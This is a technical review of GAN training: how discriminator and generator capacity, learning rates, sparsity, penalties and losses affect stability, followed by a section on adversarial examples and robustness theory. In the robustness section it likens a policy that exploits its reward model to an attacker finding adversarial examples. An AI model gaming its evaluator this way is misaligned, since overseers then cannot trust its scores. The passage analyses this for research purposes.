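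Biau and colleagues measured the balance between the two networks by pairing generators and discriminators of depth 2, 3, 5 and 7, each with 20 units per hidden layer, in all 16 combinations. The data came from mixtures of one, four or nine Gaussian clusters in two dimensions. The networks are tiny, with 81 to 2,181 parameters in the discriminators, but in two dimensions researchers can estimate the Wasserstein distance directly from samples, without a discriminator. Biau and colleagues trained each combination with five random seeds and recorded the largest distance and the average recall, which measures how much of the real distribution the generator covers.

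A deeper discriminator improved both measures at every generator depth. A deeper generator seemed to make both worse when the discriminator's depth was fixed. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained on 5,000 data points instead of unlimited data. With nine clusters, a generator of depth 7 did poorly against a discriminator of depth 3, and swapping the two depths gave much better results. The researchers repeated the grid on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), measuring distances between the features of a separate classifier. Deep generators with shallow discriminators again gave the worst results.

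In the decomposition, the optimisation error outweighed the approximation error. This is plausible for such simple data because a shallow generator can already approximate a few Gaussian clusters closely, so extra depth improves the fit little and gives the generator more ways to fool the discriminator.

### Removing connections instead of layers

Deleting connections also reduces a network's capacity. In *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied the density of both networks, which is the fraction of connections each network keeps. In their main grid, they trained SNGAN, a convolutional GAN, on CIFAR-10 with generator densities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% and discriminator densities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100%. The following FID scores come from runs that kept the same connections throughout training. Lower scores are better, and the full networks scored 10.74.

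| Generator density | Discriminator at the same density | Discriminator at 50% | Discriminator at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.75 | 21.73 | 26.79 |
| 20% | 19.04 | 16.69 | 19.65 |
| 30% | 15.05 | 13.48 | 14.38 |

For each of these generators, the discriminator with half its connections gave the best score of the three. Against the sparsest generator, the full discriminator was no better than one with a tenth of the connections.

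Wang and colleagues report that training collapsed in seven of the 20 combinations. These were all six in which the discriminator was less dense than the generator, and one in which both had a density of 10%. Letting the generator replace some of its connections during training did not stop these runs from collapsing, although it often helped when the discriminator was denser than the generator. Wang and colleagues suggest that replacing connections increases the generator's effective capacity, which helps only if the discriminator can match it.

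To monitor this, they defined a *balance ratio*:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{after}}(z))] - \mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{before}}(z))]}{\mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{before}}(z))]}$$

The balance ratio is the fraction of the gap between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated images that the generator closes in one update. Suppose real images average 1.0, and generated images average −1.0 before the update and 0.1 after it. The generator has closed 1.1 of a gap of 2.0, so the ratio is 0.55. Wang and colleagues take values below about 0.3 as a sign that the discriminator is too strong and values above about 0.8 as a sign that it is too weak. When the discriminator was very sparse, the ratio first rose and then swung wildly, and FID suddenly got worse after the swings began.

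Their training method, ADAPT, starts the discriminator at the generator's density and then adds or removes connections to keep the balance ratio between 0.45 and 0.55. ADAPT can also replace connections in the generator. With no limit on the discriminator's density, ADAPT had the best FID in 13 of 16 tests, which covered four pairings of architecture and dataset at four generator densities. With SNGAN on CIFAR-10 and a generator at 10% density, its FID was 14.19, compared with 16.49 for the next best method.

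The best density ratio differed between architectures. In BigGAN, another GAN architecture, with the generator fixed at 10% density, FID on CIFAR-10 was 16.98 with a discriminator at 10% density, 18.91 at 50% and 23.48 at 100%. The sparsest discriminator worked best, whereas SNGAN did best with one five times as dense as the generator. On BigGAN, ADAPT reached an FID of 10.19 with about 10% of the arithmetic needed to train the full networks, so it must have kept the discriminator sparse for most of the run. A method that fixed the discriminator at full density used 84% of that arithmetic and scored 10.58.

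### Why larger networks need smaller steps

In an experiment on size, the learning rate can distort the result. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that GANs often diverged when they enlarged the networks and left the other settings alone. Their explanation starts with a single linear layer that has $C$ inputs, weights $w$ and output $f(x) = w \cdot x$. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one gradient step changes the weights to $w - \eta g x$. The output for the same input then changes by

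$$-\eta g \|x\|^2 \approx -\eta g C$$

The approximation holds because normalisation keeps each of the $C$ inputs at a typical size of about 1, so their squares add up to about $C$. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the width therefore doubles the change in the output at every step. To cancel this effect, Hyun and colleagues reduce the learning rate in proportion to the width:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta_{\text{base}} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{base}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

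Their smallest model has 384 channels and a learning rate of 0.0004, so the next one, with 768 channels, gets 0.0002. They tested this rule by swapping the two rates and computing FID from 5,000 generated images. The smaller model's FID worsened from 22.08 to 26.41 because it learned too slowly, and the larger one's worsened from 15.61 to 56.72 because it diverged. Someone who reused the smaller model's learning rate for the larger one would have concluded that scaling up a GAN makes it much worse.

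In the earlier experiments, Arora and Zhang kept their other settings fixed as they widened the discriminator, and Adlam and colleagues used a single learning rate. If the same argument applies to their convolutional networks, the wider discriminators also changed faster at each step, and some of the benefit may have come from these faster changes instead of the added capacity.

### Scaling transformer GANs

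Using the learning-rate rule, Hyun and colleagues trained Generative Adversarial Transformers (GAT) at four sizes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and work on compressed versions of the images. The FID scores in this table come from 50,000 images generated after 20 passes through the data.

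| Model | Generator parameters | Discriminator parameters | Capacity ratio | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 29 million | 39 million | 1.34 | 15.24 |
| GAT-B | 117 million | 105 million | 0.90 | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 409 million | 323 million | 0.79 | 4.60 |
| GAT-XL | 602 million | 468 million | 0.78 | 4.02 |

The images improved at every step up in size, while the discriminator went from the larger network to the smaller one. After 60 passes with a technique that adjusts the generator's internal style codes, GAT-XL reached an FID of 2.18, the best result for a model that generates ImageNet pictures in a single step. A discriminator can therefore train an excellent generator without having more parameters than the generator, at least when judged by FID.

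In a separate analysis, Hyun and colleagues enlarged one network at a time. Training stayed stable and FID improved in both cases, but enlarging the discriminator brought notably larger gains. They present this comparison as a plot, without a table of scores. They conclude that better feedback helps more than extra capacity in the generator.

The quality of that feedback did not depend on size alone. During training, Hyun and colleagues also pushed the discriminator's internal features towards those of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. They applied this only to the discriminator and only on real images. After ten passes through the data, FID computed from 5,000 images was as follows:

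| Model | Without DINOv2 features | With DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 51.43 | 30.09 |
| GAT-B | 35.67 | 23.07 |

GAT-S with this help beat GAT-B without it, although GAT-B's discriminator is more than twice as large. The gap is bigger than the variation among four runs of GAT-S with different random seeds, which scored between 28.9 and 31.2. Here, what the discriminator had learned from another model improved results more than tripling the combined size of the two networks did.

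### Discriminators that start from the generator's pretrained model

Many recent systems use adversarial training as a final stage for a model that can already generate images, video or sound. This is usually a diffusion model, which turns noise into a sample over many small steps. Adversarial post-training teaches it to do this in one or a few steps.

Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, initialised both networks from a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. For the generator, they first trained a version of this model to imitate the many-step original in a single step, which gave blurry results. The discriminator started from the original model, with a few small layers added to turn its features into a score. The two networks had about 16 billion parameters in total, and their capacity ratio was about 1.

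Equal size and shared knowledge did not make training stable on their own. It collapsed when Lin and colleagues applied adversarial training to the diffusion model without the imitation stage. They also had to limit how sharply the discriminator's score could change around real samples, by adding a penalty proportional to

$$\left(D(x) - D(x + \text{noise})\right)^2$$

where the noise is small. They describe this penalty as critical for preventing collapse. The adversarial stage was short, with 350 generator updates on images and then 300 on video, and they stopped the image stage before quality began to fall. The finished model produced two seconds of high-definition video in a single step.

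*Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used the same sequence of pretraining, imitation and then adversarial post-training on real recordings to generate music and sound effects. Its generators have 459 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, so the recipe works over a sixfold range of generator sizes. These figures exclude the discriminators, so they can't be used to calculate the capacity ratio between the two networks.

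Unlike the randomly initialised discriminators of 2017, a discriminator that starts from a pretrained model has already learned most of what the generator has learned about images or video before adversarial training begins. Lin and colleagues did not compare discriminators of different sizes, so their result shows that an equal-sized discriminator can be enough under these conditions, but not that a smaller one would have failed.

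### Capacity ratio or absolute size?

Enlarging the discriminator while keeping the generator fixed raises the discriminator's absolute size and the capacity ratio by the same factor. The studies by Arora and Zhang and by Adlam and colleagues therefore cannot separate the effects of the two. The almost linear growth in variety fits the theory, in which the discriminator's absolute size sets the limit on memorisation, but the same growth would be expected if the ratio mattered instead.

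Enlarging the generator while keeping the discriminator the same size lowers the ratio of discriminator size to generator size. This worsened results in experiments by Biau and colleagues but improved them in experiments by Hyun and colleagues. Wang and colleagues saw both outcomes. With a full discriminator, FID improved from 26.79 to 11.91 as the generator's density rose from 10% to 50%. With a discriminator at 20% or 30% density, training collapsed once the generator became denser than the discriminator.

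The error decomposition could reconcile these results. On ImageNet, a small generator cannot closely match the real data, so extra capacity reduces a large approximation error. On a few Gaussian clusters, that error is already small, so extra capacity mostly adds ways to fool the discriminator. If this is right, a falling ratio does harm mainly when the generator has more capacity than the task requires or when the discriminator is already near its limit. Nobody has tested this directly by running the same grid of sizes on easy and hard data, with the learning rate adjusted for each network.

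Scaling both networks together separates the effect of absolute size from that of their ratio. In Wang and colleagues' grid, training collapsed when both densities were 10% but not when both were 20%, 30% or 50%, so the same density ratio led to different outcomes. From GAT-L to GAT-XL, FID improved from 4.60 to 4.02 while the capacity ratio hardly changed. Absolute size therefore matters, but these comparisons don't show how much of the effect comes from the generator and how much from the discriminator.

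None of these studies established a threshold capacity ratio below which training fails. The closest evidence comes from SNGAN, where every discriminator sparser than its generator failed. But that result covers one architecture on one dataset, and training also failed with both networks at 10%, so matching the generator's density was not enough to prevent failure. The ratio of densities also equals the capacity ratio only if the two full networks have the same number of parameters. The target range for the balance ratio doesn't provide a capacity threshold either, because that ratio measures how much of the gap the generator closes in one update. A higher learning rate for the generator could change it without changing the number of parameters in either network.

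## Can a discriminator be too strong for its generator?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger discriminator did not always help. The sparsest generators produced worse images when trained against a full discriminator than against one with fewer connections. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that many practitioners suspect training goes wrong when one network overpowers the other. If they are right, an overseer much larger than the system it evaluates might train that system less effectively than a smaller one would.

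### Why a perfect discriminator can teach nothing

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained how a perfect discriminator could stop a generator from learning. A generator might turn 128 random numbers into the 49,152 colour values of a small picture. The pictures it can produce therefore form a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, like a sheet of paper in a room. Real photographs probably lie on or near a thin surface too. Two sheets that cut through each other meet only along a line, which has no area. Similarly, almost every real or generated picture lies on only one of the two surfaces, so some discriminator can separate the real pictures from the generated ones without error.

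Arjovsky and Bottou proved that this discriminator can output exactly 1 around almost every real picture and exactly 0 around almost every generated one. It is flat in both places, and the generator learns only from the discriminator's slope at its own samples. They also proved a version for discriminators that are nearly perfect. If the discriminator's output and slope are within $\varepsilon$ of the perfect one's, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

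$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. The closer the discriminator gets to perfection, the weaker the signal.

To check this, they trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked good. After 4,000 updates, the gradient available to the generator had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude.

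### Two separated points

The effect is easy to calculate when all the real data sit at 0 and the generator puts all its samples at 2. Suppose the discriminator is a simple curve that falls from 1 to 0 around the midpoint:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(x-1)}}$$

Training makes the curve steeper, so $k$ rises. Under the original loss, the generator moves its samples to lower $\log(1 - D(x))$. The derivative of this is $kD(x)$, which is the strength of the pull towards the real data. Under the usual alternative, the generator raises $\log D(x)$, and the pull is $k(1 - D(x))$. At the generated point these come to:

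| Steepness $k$ | $D(2)$ | Pull, original loss | Pull, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | 20.0 |

As the discriminator improves, the original loss gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from. The alternative loss has the opposite problem, because its gradient keeps growing.

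Real discriminators are noisier than this curve. Arjovsky and Bottou considered a discriminator that is flat except for small random errors. The gradient of $\log D$ is the slope of $D$ divided by its output, so near a generated sample it is one tiny error divided by another. If the two errors are independent, the result follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that its variance is infinite. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their DCGAN experiments the gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the discriminator trained, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

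With the Wasserstein loss, the best critic for these two points is $f(x) = -x$. Its slope is −1 everywhere, and the Lipschitz condition stops further training from making it steeper. The generator receives a gradient of size 1 whether its samples are at 2 or at 0.01, so training the critic for longer does no harm. But the gradient also doesn't shrink as the samples approach 0. A generator at 0.05 that moves in steps of 0.1 lands at −0.05, the critic's slope then has to reverse, and the samples can keep jumping from one side of 0 to the other.

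A discriminator can also fail at a distance because of its shape. Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2022), in *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators*, studied discriminators that score a point by its similarity to real and generated points. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how far this similarity reaches. If the discriminator trains until it converges, their formula for the loss implies that a generated point at distance $t$ from a real one feels a pull of

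$$\frac{t}{\lambda\sigma^2}\, e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on the discriminator's parameters. For $t = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the pull is 0.61 at a width of 1, about 0.01 at a width of 10, and about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ at a width of 0.1. In simulations with four or ten real points, training failed most often at small widths. Some generated points wandered off for good, and in one run two of them settled near the same real point. Very wide kernels gave smooth gradients but could not separate the distributions well.

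### Goodfellow's case for an overpowering discriminator

At about the same time, Goodfellow argued in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that "it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator". In Goodfellow's view, GANs work by estimating the ratio between the density of the real data and that of the generated data, and only an optimal discriminator estimates it correctly. If the generator's gradient vanishes, the remedy is to change the loss and leave the discriminator as strong as it is. If the gradient becomes too large because the discriminator is overconfident, Goodfellow recommends one-sided label smoothing, which trains the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real images. The best possible output is then

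$$D^*(x) = \frac{0.9\,p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

and extreme confidence about real images costs the discriminator something.

If the discriminator should always be optimal, giving it several updates for each generator update should help, but Goodfellow acknowledged that in practice this usually brought no clear improvement. He also warned in the tutorial that the discriminator learns the ratio from examples, so overfitting or underfitting can make the estimate inaccurate.

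The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A density ratio is a useful guide only where both densities are above zero. In the two-point example, the ratio is infinite at 0 and zero at 2, and even a perfect estimate at those points doesn't indicate which direction the generator should move in. Goodfellow's argument therefore depends on some overlap between the distributions, which Arjovsky and Bottou say is missing.

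One of their remedies creates that overlap by adding random noise to both real and generated samples before they reach the discriminator. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the optimal discriminator for the two points is the curve above with $k = 2/s^2$. For $s = 1$, the steepness cannot exceed 2 and the pull under the original loss at the generated point is 0.24, however large the discriminator is and however long it trains. For $s = 0.1$, the steepness can reach 200 and the pull vanishes again, so the noise has to be large enough relative to the distance between the two points.

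Later work supported Goodfellow's advice to fix the loss, though it did not show that any loss makes a strong discriminator safe. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, reports that GANs learned distributions where the theory behind the vanishing-gradient argument predicts failure. It also found that gradient penalties, which limit the discriminator's slope, helped just as much with losses for which the theory gives no reason to expect a benefit. The theory describes an optimal discriminator, which ordinary training may never produce.

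### Capacity, speed and fit

A discriminator can be "too strong" in at least three ways. It can have a large capacity, or it can learn quickly relative to the generator, through a higher learning rate or more updates. It can also fit its training images so closely that it recognises them individually instead of learning what real images have in common. These often occur together, since a large network can memorise more, but an experimenter can change one while holding the others roughly constant. The curve in the two-point example has only two adjustable numbers, its steepness and its midpoint, and it became too strong through training alone.

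### Learning faster than the generator

Theoretical work on learning speed supports keeping the discriminator ahead of the generator. Heusel and colleagues analysed training in which the generator changes much more slowly than the discriminator, so that the discriminator can approach its best response to each version of the generator. They proved that under certain conditions the two networks converge to a local equilibrium, where neither can gain from a small change. One condition is that the discriminator would converge if the generator stopped changing. The result requires the discriminator to keep up with the generator, and still holds when the discriminator is well ahead.

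A simplified model shows what happens when the discriminator falls behind. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the generator with a cloud of $N$ points that move according to the discriminator's slope. The real data were eight small clusters arranged in a circle. In a real generator, every sample depends on the same parameters, so an update that moves one sample moves the others too. The model represents this with two numbers, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and point $a$ moves with velocity

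$$\frac{dX_a}{dt} = \alpha\left[\frac{g_1 - g_2}{N}\,\nabla D(X_a) + g_2\,\langle \nabla D \rangle\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the generator's learning rate. The first term follows the slope at the point itself, and the second follows the average slope over the whole cloud. When $g_2 = 0$, each point goes its own way and the cloud soon spreads over all eight clusters. When $g_2/g_1 = 1/5$, the cloud stays together and travels from cluster to cluster with the discriminator chasing it, which is a form of mode collapse.

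With 200 points and a ratio of 1/5, the average slope carries 50 times the weight of the local one. The cloud can split only if the discriminator's score is lowest almost exactly at the cloud's centre, so that the slopes on either side cancel. Neural networks tend to learn broad features first and fine ones later, so this precision takes time. Durr and colleagues found that the more strongly the points moved together, the more updates the discriminator needed for each generator update. With standard ReLU neurons, the boundary between collapse and success followed a power law. Raising the discriminator's learning rate had a similar effect to giving it more updates. The discriminator's architecture stayed the same within each set of runs, so a change in its capacity can't explain why extra updates prevented collapse.

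They also tried a penalty on the gradients that drive the generator, and an intermediate strength worked best. When the penalty was too weak, the points kept swinging between clusters, and when it was too strong, they moved so slowly that they had not spread out by the end of the run.

At a much larger scale, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, which had two to four times as many parameters as earlier models. Its images were far better than any previous GAN's on ImageNet, but training eventually collapsed, with quality falling from its peak to its lowest point within a few hundred updates. To find out why, they went back to copies of the model saved 10,000 or 20,000 updates before a collapse, changed one setting and continued:

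- Lowering the discriminator's learning rate caused immediate collapse.
- Lowering the generator's learning rate delayed collapse, in some cases by more than 100,000 updates, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse.
- Raising either learning rate caused immediate collapse.
- Giving the discriminator more updates either did nothing or delayed collapse at a similar cost to learning.

The most extreme version of the experiment froze one of the networks. With the generator frozen, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly approached zero. With the discriminator frozen, the generator collapsed immediately and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. A discriminator that stops learning is therefore far more dangerous than one that gets ahead. However, getting ahead was not enough to keep training stable, and it had the drawback that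 the generator stopped making progress.

### Fitting the training images too closely

Brock and colleagues also tested whether BigGAN's discriminators had memorised their data. The discriminators classified more than 98% of ImageNet's training images correctly but only 50 to 55% of its held-out validation images, which is no better than guessing. They took this gap as confirmation of memorisation. The generator had evidently not copied the training set, since its samples looked clearly different from the closest training images. Brock and colleagues concluded that memorisation is compatible with the discriminator's job, which is to pass on what is in the training data rather than generalise.

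Memorisation might still destabilise training. Once the discriminator classifies every real image correctly and confidently, those images stop producing gradients. Only generated images still train it, and they push its scores down. Eventually it may start rejecting real images and receive a large, sudden correction. Brock and colleagues proposed this to explain spikes they saw in the discriminator's weights. If they are right, a loss that never stops producing gradients might help, but when they tried one, the Wasserstein loss, training was stable for no more than a few thousand updates, even with gradient penalties.

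A penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images did stop the collapse. The penalty, known as $R_1$, is

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}\left[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. At the usual strength of 10, training was stable but the Inception Score fell by 45%. At a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse in this test, the score still fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the discriminator during training, involved a similar trade-off. Brock and colleagues got better images by leaving the discriminator less constrained and keeping a copy of the model from before the collapse.

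Brock and colleagues report that a smaller discriminator made training worse, which suggests that memorisation was not the whole problem. However, the number of parameters is not a reliable guide here. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the original BigGAN had 88.0 million parameters in its discriminator and 70.4 million in its generator. A version with four times as many layers had 34.6 million and 50.4 million. The ratio of discriminator to generator parameters fell from 1.25 to 0.69, yet FID improved from 8.7 to 5.7.

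More data helped without any of these drawbacks. Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, an internal Google collection about a hundred times larger than ImageNet. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates. Doubling the width of both networks from 64 to 128 channels improved FID from 23.48 to 13.75, whereas the same change had brought no benefit on ImageNet. The JFT-300M images were also more varied and complex, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more of them.

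### Growing and shrinking the discriminator

A cleaner test keeps the type of image the same and changes only how many there are. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator*, trained StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, on 100, 2,000 or 140,000 photographs of faces. The largest set consisted of 70,000 photographs and their mirror images. They left the generator alone and tried four discriminators. Two had a fixed width. One started at half width and gained new filters (the units that detect visual patterns) as training went on. The last started at full width and used a shrinking, randomly chosen subset of its filters at each step. They named the approach DynamicD and measured FID:

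| Discriminator | 100 images | 2,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | 179.21 | 78.82 | 3.75 |
| Half width | 137.31 | 63.36 | 4.73 |
| Growing from half to full | 181.03 | 63.16 | 3.53 |
| Shrinking from full to half | 50.37 | 23.47 | 3.74 |

The ranking of the two fixed discriminators depends on the amount of data. Halving the width helped with 100 or 2,000 images and hurt with 140,000. The generator was the same in every run, so the full-width discriminator's size relative to the generator cannot explain its poor results. At the same capacity ratio, it did badly with 2,000 images and well with 140,000.

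Reduced capacity can't explain why the shrinking discriminator succeeded with little data. It had more filters available than the half-width discriminator for almost all of training, yet its FID was far lower. A more likely reason is the random choice of filters, which gives the generator a slightly different discriminator at each step and makes it harder for any one of them to memorise the images. Yang and colleagues note that the method in effect introduces several discriminators.

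A full-width discriminator can also do well on little data if something else prevents overfitting. With 2,000 images, ADA, which randomly alters images before they reach the discriminator, achieved an FID of 15.62 without shrinking the discriminator. Another method, which used pretrained vision models as discriminators, achieved 8.18. Both did better than shrinking the discriminator alone. With only 100 images, shrinking did better than ADA, with an FID of 50.37 against 82.17.

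How much data is enough depends on the task. For ordinary face pictures, 140,000 images were enough. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator to produce faces that stay consistent from different viewpoints, the same 140,000 were too few, and shrinking the discriminator again worked better, improving FID from 8.13 to 7.60. Enlarging the discriminator helped most on three million photographs of bedrooms, where FID improved from 5.65 to 4.01.

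### How far a regularised loss removes the need for balancing

BigGAN's slope penalty applied only to real images. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* why this may not be enough. A powerful discriminator can have a gentle slope around the real images and a steep one around the generated images, particularly early in training, when the two sets are far apart. They added a second penalty, $R_2$, of the same form for generated images.

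They also changed what the discriminator compares. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, even if they end up in one place. Huang and colleagues used a *relativistic* loss, which depends on the difference

$$D(G(z)) - D(x)$$

between the scores of a generated image and a real one. Each generated image has to compete with particular real images, which discourages the generator from ignoring part of the data. They proved that with either penalty, training converges if it starts close enough to the solution. The proof relies on the discriminator becoming flat once the generated distribution matches the real one, so that nothing pushes the generator away again. The gradient penalty commonly used with Wasserstein GANs lacks this property because it favours a slope of 1 even at the solution, which is the hopping problem from the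 two-point example.

To test the loss, they used images made of three stacked digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations:

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |

Training with only the relativistic loss and $R_1$ still diverged when the penalty's strength was varied from 0.1 to 100. Adding the second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss restored the missing variety.

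This stability let Huang and colleagues remove a long list of tricks from StyleGAN2 and replace its outdated architecture. The resulting model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement came from the architecture. In shorter runs, changing the loss on the stripped-down model reduced FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new architecture then lowered it to 7.05.

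R3GAN shows that a good loss can replace many stabilising tricks, but it is weaker evidence that the balance between the networks no longer matters. In the face experiments, both networks in the final design had roughly 23 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues did not test what happens when one is much larger. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN's two networks had about 40 million parameters in total and reached an FID of 1.96. StyleGAN-XL, which has a 125-million-parameter discriminator and an 18-million-parameter generator, scored slightly better, at 1.85, with the help of a pretrained image classifier. A discriminator seven times larger than its generator can therefore work very well, though it was hardly necessary here. Huang and colleagues did not test their model on high-resolution ImageNet images or text-to-image generation, so it is unclear whether the loss would have removed BigGAN's trade-off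 between stability and quality.

### Does capacity do harm in itself?

The harm in these experiments came mostly from how the discriminator used its capacity. When it had too few training images, it memorised them. More data, altered images or random filters reduced the damage without permanently shrinking the network. More data would not fix flat gradients, because a discriminator with unlimited examples could still separate two thin surfaces perfectly. Noise, a different loss or a limit on the discriminator's slope addresses that problem in large discriminators as well as small ones.

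The sparse networks tested by Wang and colleagues are the main evidence that a discriminator's capacity might itself be harmful. Their discriminators all trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a sparse BigGAN generator did much better against an equally sparse discriminator than against a full one. Perhaps a very limited generator cannot act on detailed feedback, just as a policy learns nothing from a judge that fails every answer it can give. But the full discriminator may also be able to memorise 50,000 images, and a denser network may change more with each update at the same learning rate. Repeating the comparison with many more images and separately tuned learning rates would show whether the full discriminator still does worse.

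## Does scale protect a model from adversarial attack?

The generator in a GAN searches for samples that its discriminator will mistake for real ones. Researchers have run similar searches against other networks of many sizes, from small image classifiers to language models with billions of parameters. The results show how much a network's size protects it when an opponent looks for its mistakes.

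### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, although a person would still give the original answer. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture of a horse usually still looks like a horse after such a change, but an ordinary classifier may label it a truck.

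*Robust accuracy* is the share of all inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack makes wrong. If a model classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly and the attack overturns 18 of those answers, the attack success rate is 20% and the robust accuracy is 72%. Because the attack success rate excludes the ten original mistakes, it separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

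The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. For a classifier $f$ with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. A GAN's objective has the same form. However, the opponent in this case is usually a search that starts afresh on each input, so it has no parameter count of its own, and researchers measure its strength by how much computation it uses.

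A policy that exploits its evaluator has in effect found adversarial examples for it. An answer that scores highly without being good fools a reward model much as an altered photograph fools a classifier. The policy has more freedom than the attacker in the image tests because it can write any answer, but it normally learns only from the scores, while many image attacks also use the classifier's gradients.

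### Why a smooth fit takes many parameters

One theoretical reason to expect larger networks to be more robust is that their outputs may not have to change as sharply. Suppose a classifier should output 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope its output can have. An attacker has to move the image of a cat a distance of at least $1/L$ to push the output from 1 to 0. This distance is 1 if $L = 1$, but only 0.1 if $L = 10$.

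Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on $L$. Take $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, with labels that nobody could predict perfectly from the inputs, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared error of the best possible predictor. If a network with $p$ parameters fits the training data with an average squared error of $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$, then with high probability

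$$L \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $c$ is a constant, if one ignores logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ points somehow, but keeping $L$ near 1 takes on the order of $nd$.

The proof counts functions, much as Arora and colleagues counted discriminators:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, and suppose every label is 1 or −1 at random.
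2. Assume that the data satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function gives almost the same output for nearly all inputs. The function then cannot output 1 for a large share of inputs and −1 for another large share. One of these shares must be smaller than about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
3. The chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
4. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$.

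This chance is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the square root in the theorem. With 60,000 data points in 100 dimensions, $nd$ is 6 million. Ignoring the constants, a network with 6 million parameters could fit the data with an $L$ of about 1. With 240,000 parameters, $L$ would be at least 5, and with 60,000 parameters, it would be at least 10.

In practice, $d$ is hard to choose. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so counting every pixel gives a threshold of 47 million parameters. But the pixels of a handwritten digit do not vary independently, so far fewer numbers may be enough to describe each image. Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a threshold of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment that they cite, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST classifiers jumped from about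 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative, but the theorem came closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per data point.

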